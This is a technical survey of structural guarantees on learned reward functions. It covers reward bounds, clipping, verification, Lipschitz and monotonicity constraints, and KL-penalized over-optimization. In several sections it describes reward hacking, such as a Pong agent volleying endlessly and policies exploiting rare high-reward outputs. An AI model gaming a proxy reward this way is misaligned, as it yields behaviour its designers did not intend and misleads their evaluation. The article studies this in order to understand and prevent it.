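# Structural guarantees on learned reward functions: global bounds, temporal-logic constraints and combination with safety mechanisms

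## Learned rewards and what it means to guarantee a property of one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. For chess, a programmer can write it in one line that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For most practical work, nobody knows how to write it, so engineers often train a separate model on human judgements of behaviour and use its output as the reward. This learned reward is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters which behaviour it will score highly.

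Engineers can still prove some properties of a learned reward function, for instance that its output never leaves a fixed range, or that it gives no reward once a robot has broken a stated rule. An auditor can check such a proof without knowing whether the reward captures what people want. That makes these structural guarantees attractive, but their main limitation is that they don't show whether it does.

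### A warehouse robot as a decision problem

For example, a robot might have to carry parcels from a loading dock to shelves without ever entering a marked zone where people work. A learned reward model scores each step of the robot's behaviour between 0 and 1.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) use a similar robot in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* to show why writing the reward by hand is hard. The designer has to decide when to give a reward, how to weigh a delivery against a collision, and how finely to reward partial progress, and all of these choices change what the robot learns. They attribute the difficulty to using the reward both to state the task and to guide the learner towards it.

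The standard formal model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries), a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, here 0.99. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The learner is normally given the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, so it has to learn what its actions do by trying them, in the warehouse or in a simulator.

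A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions: for each state it gives a probability to each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted by powers of γ, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

An optimal policy maximizes J. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, as much as the same reward now. Discounting therefore gives the robot a reason to hurry, even though no designer explicitly specified speed.

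### Learning the reward from comparisons

People are bad at scoring behaviour consistently but better at saying which of two examples they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run in parallel: the agent acts and improves its policy against the current reward model, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips and picks the better of each pair, and the reward model updates to fit those choices.

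The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of predicted rewards over clip A. The model then sets the probability that the person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose both clips last ten steps. In clip A the robot steers around the people zone and the reward model gives it 0.7 per step, 7 in total. In clip B it cuts a corner of the zone and gets 0.5 per step, 5 in total. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the person picks B, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the network to narrow the gap between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for lapses in attention by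 assuming that one answer in ten is random, which would lower the 0.88 to 0.84.

The method needs little data. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour of work, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The Bradley–Terry model is still the usual choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the standard basis for a reward model, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it as one of two ways to fit rewards for a simulated robot arm, with a vision-language model in place of the human labeller.

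The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Subtracting 0.3 from every step in both clips lowers the totals to 4 and 2 but leaves the predicted probability at 0.88. Many reward functions therefore fit the same comparisons equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device and that engineers should judge it by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. The formula also does not limit the scores. If the robot's reward must stay between 0 and 1, the designers have to add that limit themselves, for example by clipping or squashing the output.

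### The proxy and the intended reward

The intended reward scores behaviour the way the designers want. They never write it down in full, and if they could, they would not need to learn a reward. The robot trains on a proxy reward instead. The two rewards can differ because labellers make mistakes, two-second video clips omit information, and some behaviour does not appear in any clip. The missing behaviour is probably the hardest problem to fix, since training on the reward changes what the robot does and keeps producing behaviour that nobody has judged.

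Christiano and colleagues observed this in the video game Pong. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the intended reward, and the agent maximised that part. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a high proxy reward through behaviour that the intended reward does not favour.

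Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the intended reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, but only because the robot has few policies to choose from. They proved that once the robot may also randomise freely, a reversal always exists unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.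 They acknowledge that the definition is strict, because it depends only on whether such a pair of policies exists, not on whether training would ever move from one to the other.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, thought this too strict to describe real proxies, which designers pick because they work on ordinary behaviour. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the intended reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits (here π0, the robot's policy before training on the reward). They define reward hacking as optimising that proxy in a way that leaves the intended reward lower than under the base policy. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, but optimising it broke the correlation in their traffic simulation. A learned reward that fits its data well meets their definition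 of a proxy, so a good fit does not protect against hacking.

### What a structural guarantee consists of

A structural guarantee is a property of a reward, or of the system built around it, that holds for every input in a stated domain and that an auditor can check without knowing the intended reward. A complete statement of one has four parts:

- The property itself, such as "the output lies between 0 and 1".
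- The domain, meaning the exact set of inputs: say, every combination of state and action that the robot's software can represent, whether or not it ever occurred in the data.
- The assumptions, such as that the robot runs the same network that the auditor analysed.
- The method of proof. This may be an argument from how the designers built the network, a run of a verification program, or a check of every case when the cases are few.

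Researchers who verify neural networks use much the same form. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write a property as an implication: if the input x belongs to a set X, the output f(x) belongs to a set Y. They call a verification method sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. Testing cannot give this assurance, because it covers only finitely many of a network's effectively infinite inputs.

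Whether a property holds can depend on the domain of inputs it is claimed for. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example, the function f(x) = x with the claim that its output is at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1. The claim is false because the input 0.99 gives an output of 0.99. It becomes true if the inputs are restricted to the range from 1 to 1.1.

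The assumptions behind a guarantee matter just as much and are easier to forget. Verification programs usually analyse a network as if it were computed in exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed networks, because the proofs were correct only for the exact-arithmetic versions.

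### Statistical guarantees and semantic correctness

Learning theory offers another kind of assurance, a statistical guarantee: with high probability, the average error is small on data like the training data. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove one for rewards learned from comparisons. They measure regret, the intended reward lost, on average over states, when one always takes the action that the learned reward ranks highest. With N comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the regret shrinks in proportion to

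$$N^{-\beta/[(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)]}$$

where d is the dimension of the input, β measures how smooth the intended reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear-cut people's preferences are. For d = 10 and β = 2 with no assumption of clear preferences (α = 0), halving this bound takes about two million times as many comparisons. As α approaches 1 it takes 128 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and real learning may go much faster.

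This result is statistical because it bounds an average over states. Suppose states in the people zone make up 0.1% of the distribution of states, and the intended reward runs from 0 to 1. A learned reward that leads to the worst possible action in all of those states adds at most 0.001 to the regret. A structural guarantee that covers every state in the people zone allows no such exception. However, the theorem of Luo and colleagues concerns closeness to the intended reward, which a structural guarantee does not address. The theorem relies on assumptions (the intended reward is smooth and bounded, and people choose according to a known formula) that an auditor cannot confirm without already knowing the intended reward.

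A good estimate of the reward also does not ensure a good policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that, when the intended reward is linear, the standard estimate converges to it, yet a policy trained on that estimate can fail. A pessimistic estimate, which gives lower values to options with little data, produces better policies if the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

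A proxy is semantically correct to the extent that it agrees with the intended reward about which behaviour is better, and fully correct if the two rank all policies in the same order. Structural checks do not test for this. For example, if a reward r always lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − r, which reverses the ranking of every pair of policies. Written rules have a similar problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents based on language models, reports that machine translations of safety requirements into formal languages usually have valid syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

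### The reward, the policy and the whole system

A guarantee can be about the reward function, about the policy trained on it, or about the complete system with its safety components. A guarantee about one is easily mistaken for a guarantee about another.

Suppose an auditor has proved that the robot's reward is 0, its lowest possible value, in every state inside the people zone. Outside the zone, the reward is 1 at the moment of delivery, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The short route crosses the zone and delivers after 20 steps, for a discounted return of 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The detour takes 60 steps, for a return of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. The optimal policy therefore takes the short route through the people zone. The proof is correct, but it doesn't keep the robot out of the zone, because the reward is also 0 everywhere else until delivery.

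Even a proof about the optimal policy would not guarantee the robot's behavior, because training may end with a different policy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system may fail to adopt a goal as intended even when its designers specified it correctly.

A filter between the policy and the motors can block any move across the zone's boundary. If it works, the system never enters the zone, but the policy is unchanged and still picks the forbidden move, so the robot may stand at the boundary all day and deliver nothing. Conversely, even if the policy always keeps out of the zone, a separate collision-avoidance routine on the same robot can swerve around a fallen box and into the zone.

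Dalrymple and colleagues require three things for a guarantee about a whole system: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification relative to the model. Bounding a reward function takes far less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system. A proof about a reward function alone is a partial guarantee of this kind. Some evidence suggests that partial guarantees combine poorly. In an experiment Dantas and colleagues describe, a filter stopped 94% of the unsafe actions of tool-using agents. In most settings the agents still finished fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes around the filter. This is a single study, as they point out,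 and nobody has replicated it yet.

Designers give learned rewards structural guarantees in three main ways. A global bound keeps the reward between two fixed numbers for every possible input. A temporal-logic constraint ties the reward to a formula about what happens over a whole run, such as "the parcel eventually arrives, and the robot always stays outside the people zone", written in a language such as linear temporal logic (LTL). A combination with a safety mechanism pairs the learned reward with something else that restrains the robot. *RECREG* (2026) distinguishes methods that build safety into the learning objective, as penalties and constraints do, from external mechanisms such as shields, which change the agent's actions directly.

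## Global bounds on a reward: definition, construction and checking

A global bound is the simplest structural guarantee for a learned reward. It consists of two fixed numbers, m and M, such that

$$m \le r(s, a) \le M$$

for every state s and action a in the stated domain. For the warehouse robot, m is 0, M is 1, and the domain is every combination of state and action that its software can represent.

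A global bound differs from a range observed in data. Suppose the robot's reward model has given scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on a million recorded steps. If nothing limits the network's output, it may give 40 on the next step, for example when a camera fails and sends an image unlike any in the data. Some systems divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which can keep the scaled rewards in a fixed range while the raw ones grow without limit. A bound can also be one-sided. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the reward by multiplying and adding non-negative quantities, so it cannot fall below 0, but the construction sets no upper limit.

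A bound on the reward's error, unlike a bound on its range, limits the distance between the proxy and the intended reward. If the robot's reward were always within 0.1 of the intended reward, it would be close to semantically correct, whereas two rewards that both lie between 0 and 1 can still differ by 1 on some inputs. Luo and colleagues assume a finite range in their theorem and prove the limit on regret.

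### From a bounded step to a bounded return

If no single reward is larger than B in absolute value, the discounted return cannot exceed the sum of a geometric series:

$$\left|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t B = \frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

For the robot, B is 1 and γ is 0.99, so the limit is 100. Its rewards are never negative, so every return lies between 0 and 100. With γ = 0.999, the same reward model would have a limit of 1,000.

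A run can satisfy the return bound and still break the step bound. For example, a run whose only nonzero reward is 60 has a return of at most 60, which is under the bound of 100, but that reward exceeds the step bound of 1.

Without discounting, the bound B on the reward per step no longer limits the return by itself. A reward of 1 per step adds up to T after T steps. After 101 steps, a reward of 0.01 per step for standing still adds up to more than a single delivery reward of 1. If every run stops after at most H steps, the return is bounded by BH.

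Theorems about policies often need such a limit. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), for example, studies how much value a policy can lose when an adversary disturbs its observations, and its main theorem assumes a reward between 0 and some R_max. For the robot, the bound alone shows that this loss is at most 100, which is a weak result because 100 is the whole range of possible returns.

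### Rescaling leaves the optimal policy alone

One way to bring a reward into a range is to multiply it by a positive constant c and add a constant d, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. In the discounted setting where runs never end, the value of every policy changes in the same way:

$$J'(\pi) = c\,J(\pi) + \frac{d}{1-\gamma}$$

The added term is the same for every policy and c is positive, so the ranking of policies does not change. Subtracting m and dividing by M − m rescales a reward that runs from m to M to lie between 0 and 1. Every reward with a finite range therefore has a version between 0 and 1 with the same optimal policies, so a bound obtained by rescaling alone does not constrain behaviour. For example, a reward that gives a million for crossing the people zone and 1 for a delivery lies between 0 and 1 after division by a million, and the robot still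 crosses the zone whenever it can.

The added constant matters when runs vary in length. Suppose the robot's reward is −1 for a collision, 0 for an ordinary step and 1 for a delivery, which ends the run. Adding 1 and halving puts the reward between 0 and 1, but an ordinary step now gives 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that delivers after 20 ordinary steps collects about 9.9, while one that wanders forever without colliding collects 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so the rescaled reward favors never delivering. Designers can fix this by treating the finished run as a state that keeps giving 0.5 per step, so that the formula applies again.

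Fitting rewards to comparisons can create a related problem. Luo and colleagues set the level of the reward by requiring that the rewards of all actions in a state sum to zero, which leaves the predicted choices between those actions unchanged. This is harmless if no decision affects later ones. For the robot, however, it could mean subtracting a different constant in each state, which changes which states are worth visiting.

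The constant can also slow learning, even when it does not change the optimal policy. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes a video game with a large negative reward at every step. Value estimates usually start near zero, and in this game their average can take 500 million frames to become accurate.

### Clipping and squashing change preferences

Clipping replaces every reward above M with M and every reward below m with m. A sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps all real numbers smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps them into the range from −1 to 1. All three methods bound the reward even when its original range is unknown, but they can reverse preferences between uncertain outcomes.

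Imagine that the robot can choose between a fast route that pays 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a slow route that always pays 4. The expected rewards are:

| Treatment of the reward | Fast route | Slow route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Fast |
| Division by 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fast |
| Clipping at 4 | 2 | 4 | Slow |
| Sigmoid | 0.75 | 0.98 | Slow |

Clipping makes the robot more cautious here, but clipping from below can make it reckless. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 in 99% of cases and −100 in the remaining 1%, when the robot hits someone. Its expected reward is −0.01, so standing still for a reward of 0 is better. If the designers clip rewards at −1, the shortcut's expected reward rises to 0.98 and the robot takes it, because the clipped reward no longer reflects that a collision is far worse than a small delay.

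The sigmoid preserves the order of individual scores in exact arithmetic. In single precision, inputs of 20 and 30 both give exactly 1, so the difference between two very high scores disappears. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so where designers centre it determines which score differences change the reward most. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference response before applying the sigmoid, which makes the output the predicted probability that a person prefers the new response to the reference.

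A bound also limits how strong a preference the Bradley–Terry model can represent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the totals for two ten-step clips differ by at most 10, so the predicted probability that one is preferred can reach 0.99995. If people compare single steps, the difference is at most 1 and the probability can only reach about 0.73, so the model can't fit a choice on which all labellers agree. Designers can avoid this by fitting an unbounded score first and squashing it afterwards, or by multiplying the difference by a constant inside the formula.

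### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The best-known use of clipping was mainly to stabilize training rather than for safety. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind presented DQN, an agent that learned dozens of Atari video games with one set of training parameters. They clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 because scores differ enormously between games and large rewards cause large, disruptive updates to the network.

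*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) argues that clipping changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet far less, but after clipping each is worth 1. The agent then maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it gets. The paper proposes PopArt, which leaves the rewards unchanged and normalises the learning targets (the estimates of return that the network learns to predict). It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets Y, and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the weights of the last layer so that the predictions in original units stay exactly the same.

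PopArt comes with a bound of its own. If each new target has weight β in the running statistics, then

$$\left|\frac{Y_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

whatever the targets are. For β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100. This holds for every possible sequence of data, but it is not a global bound on the reward. With μ = 0, a normalised target of 100 stands for 100 points when σ is 1 and for 100,000 points when σ is 1,000. The limit protects the size of the updates and says nothing fixed about the rewards themselves.

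In van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments, the agent with PopArt, which trained on the true reward, did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games. The median difference was small (+0.4%), but behaviour changed considerably. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large reward, but scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. They attributed this lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead.

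Later work supports that reading. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. PopArt's normalisation made unclipped rewards workable, but clipping still gave a higher median score, at 110% of human performance compared with 101% without clipping. Without PopArt, the same agent barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed close to 0% without it. *Return-based Scaling* suggests that clipping helps because collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats clipping, and training with a different discount from the one used in evaluation, as ways of modifying the agent's objective. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most Atari agents with unclipped rewards by then squashed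 the predicted values instead of the rewards.

### How an auditor checks a bound

The easiest way to check a global bound is to look at the network's last operation. If it is a sigmoid, the output lies between 0 and 1 for every real input and any weights, so the auditor doesn't have to analyse the rest of the network, however large it is. The check also avoids most of the rounding problems that make other verification methods fail, because the sigmoid maps whatever number it receives into the range. The auditor still has to check that the sigmoid never receives "not a number" (NaN), a value that arises, for instance, from dividing zero by zero, because a sigmoid passes it through unchanged. The training program must also use the sigmoid's output directly, since a later multiplication or an added penalty can take the reward outside the range.

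If the output layer is linear, the auditor has to follow the possible values through the network. Consider a toy reward that depends on one input x between 0 and 1, the robot's progress towards the shelf. It has two hidden units with the common activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0):

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad r = h_1 - h_2$$

The reward rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1. Interval propagation computes a range for each unit in turn. This gives 0 to 2 for h₁ and 0 to 1 for h₂, so r lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x.

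A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For a unit with input s between l < 0 and u > 0, the output t satisfies t ≥ 0, t ≥ s and t ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l). In the example, the last inequality becomes h₂ ≤ x. Then r = 2x − h₂ is at least x, which is never negative, and h₂ ≥ 2x − 1 keeps r at or below 1, which proves the exact bound. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) explains that all such relaxations are sound because they maximise over a set that contains every real behaviour of the network, so the true maximum cannot be higher than the computed one. The method is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a bound that holds.

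A complete solver avoids this by considering two cases for each undecided ReLU, active and inactive. Twenty undecided ReLUs can mean about a million cases. Gokavarapu and colleagues state that every complete method needs exponential time for some families of networks. Computer scientists have shown only that the problem is NP-complete, so this claim rests on the standard but unproved assumption that such problems have no fast general solution. Gokavarapu and colleagues also warn that failing to find an input with a reward above 1 does not prove that none exists.

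Solvers keep improving, and researchers compare them every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on the 2025 competition, in which eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. An auditor could write the claim "the output never exceeds 1" in the same formats. For a reward model built on a large language model, though, a bounded output layer seems far more practical than checking the bound with a solver.

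### Lipschitz limits

A reward between 0 and 1 can still jump from 1 to 0 when the robot moves by a millimetre. A Lipschitz bound rules this out. A function f has Lipschitz bound K if

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le K \, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. If the robot's reward has a bound of 0.5 per metre, a move of 10 centimetres changes it by at most 0.05. The same limit can get in the way of what people want. A reward that should fall from 1 to 0 exactly at the edge of the people zone would need at least two metres to do so.

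*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) points out that networks made of standard parts always have some finite Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Calling a reward network Lipschitz is therefore informative only if we also know how large the constant is. Computing the smallest valid constant is hard, so engineers usually multiply upper bounds for the layers. For a matrix, this bound is its spectral norm, the most by which it can stretch a vector. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give a bound of 1,024 for the network, even if its output never changes nearly that fast.

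For transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many reward models, a small bound greatly reduces accuracy. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified it and capped the spectral norms of the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee. The model's activations were far smaller in practice than that bound might suggest. The largest on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, though this again describes only one batch of data.

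Global bounds work better for small networks. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers to the same accuracy, about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they deliberately perturbed the images. A robot's reward function that depends on a few dozen measurements may therefore have a useful bound where a language model can't.

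A local guarantee is often easier to obtain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the choice between two responses as a classification problem and draws on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer is frequent enough, it provably stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance of the original. However, an agent in training may move beyond that distance, where the proof no longer applies.

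### Monotonicity

A reward is monotone in a feature if raising the feature, with everything else fixed, never lowers the reward. Designers might require this for the robot's distance from the people zone. They can guarantee it by allowing only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses such networks, with inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, biases that are never positive, and activations capped at both ends. The auditor checks the signs of the weights. The output is lowest, at 0, when all inputs are 0 and highest when all inputs are 1, so one evaluation gives the upper bound.

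Monotone networks can still represent a wide range of reward functions. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025), which learns monotone utilities from pairwise comparisons, cites a 1997 theorem that such networks can approximate, to any accuracy, any continuous, bounded monotone function with bounded partial derivatives. It is harder to find features for which more is always better, which is not true of single camera pixels.

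Monotonicity in the input differs from monotonicity in the data. When a person prefers response y to response z, training on that choice can unexpectedly lower the score of y, as Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*. They proved that common methods still satisfy a weaker property, local pairwise monotonicity, under mild assumptions. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) defines the stronger requirement that an alternative's score must not fall when a change to the data set only favours that alternative. This is a property of the learning algorithm, so an auditor can't establish it by inspecting one finished reward network.

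Lipschitz and monotonicity claims are harder to verify than a range because they compare the network's outputs on two inputs, so a solver has to analyze two copies of the network. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) reduces this work by changing the architecture. It trains two simple auxiliary models as lower and upper bounds, and clips the output of the complex main network between them before a simple final layer. The solver then has to check only the simple parts. During training, the solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate the property, and the program adjusts the weights to remove the violation.

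If the search ends with a proof that no such pair exists, the property holds over the whole input space. Otherwise, the procedure returns only a limit on the remaining violation. Francobaldi and colleagues enforced monotonicity on synthetic data, robustness on images of handwritten digits, and fairness on three data sets about people, and accuracy was competitive with that of more specialised methods. None of these networks was a reward model, but the construction should also work for one with a modest number of inputs.

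### A machine-checked theorem and an unproved axiom

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theorem says that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which is the single-decision counterpart of the rescaling result above. The construction gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, so here too the bound excludes no preferences that satisfy the axioms.

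The paper presents the formalisation as complete, but its detailed account of the existence proof describes Lean code only for setting up the utility function and proving basic properties. It outlines the remaining steps in ordinary mathematics. The theorem concerns lotteries over finitely many outcomes, not policies in a Markov decision process.

Li also claims provable guarantees for reward models learned from comparisons. The main claim is that a model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a consistent data set with sufficient coverage. The code states this claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and "sufficient coverage" means only that the data set isn't empty. The function that should construct a utility from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome.

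As written, the axiom is false. By default the code defines the model's preferences by comparing expected utilities, but a user can substitute any other preference relation. A user could supply an incomplete relation that fits a data set with a single comparison, and the axiom would still imply that the relation is complete. Lean can derive any statement from such a contradiction. If the default is kept, the conclusion is trivially true because expected utilities are real numbers, and comparisons of real numbers are always complete and transitive. The same would hold for a reward model with random weights that had never been trained on human judgements. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so an auditor who receives a machine-checked proof about a reward can request that list and then read the definitions.

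## What a bounded reward proves about over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the intended reward falls. A bound on the reward limits what any single output can earn, so a small bound rules out one severe failure, where a policy earns a huge average reward from outputs that it almost never produces. Milder over-optimization can happen at any bound.

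### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Designers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from π0, the policy before training. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where y runs over the possible outputs. It is 0 if the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. Training then maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the divergence, in the hope that a policy close to π0 stays where the reward model is accurate.

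Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The failure arises because KL divergence charges very little for making a rare output less rare. Suppose π0 produces some exploit once in a million outputs and the trained policy produces it once in a thousand, with all other outputs in their old proportions. The divergence is

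$$0.001 \ln 1000 + 0.999 \ln \frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.006 \text{ nats}$$

If the exploit gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average reward rises by 0.001. If the exploit gets a million, the average rises by about 1,000, and the divergence is still 0.006 nats.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes. In the proof, the second distribution comes from raising the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Those rewards are all larger than t, so they add at least about c to the mean, and the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

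For example, suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the mean and produces a divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ instead, each of these changes requires a divergence of about 10 nats. Theorem 2 covers such light-tailed cases, where a limited divergence allows only a limited rise in the mean, and the rise goes to zero with the divergence.

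Theorem 3 extends the first result to policies that choose one action at a time. It assumes that each action has a deterministic outcome and that the return depends only on the final state. A language model fits these assumptions well, because generating a token just appends it to the text and the reward model scores the finished answer. The warehouse robot fits them less well, because its wheels can slip and its return depends on the whole route.

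The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the intended reward and X is the error. If V is light-tailed and X makes U heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from π0, but their intended reward is no better than π0's. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training will more often end with both a high proxy reward and a large divergence, in which case the intended reward might still improve.

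### Independent errors

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the KL penalty does work. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V grows without limit as β goes to zero. The last step of the printed proof takes for granted the limit that it should establish, but a short calculation fills the gap. The best policy for a given β multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to

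$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

as long as the average of this factor under π0 is finite. When V and X are independent under π0, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The result for V is the same as if the designers had optimised the intended reward directly.

The calculation also covers an intended reward V between 0 and 1, a case the theorem leaves out, and in that case the average of V approaches its maximum. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that error and quality are independent, which probably doesn't hold for real reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) observed the intended reward falling during optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the discrepancy.

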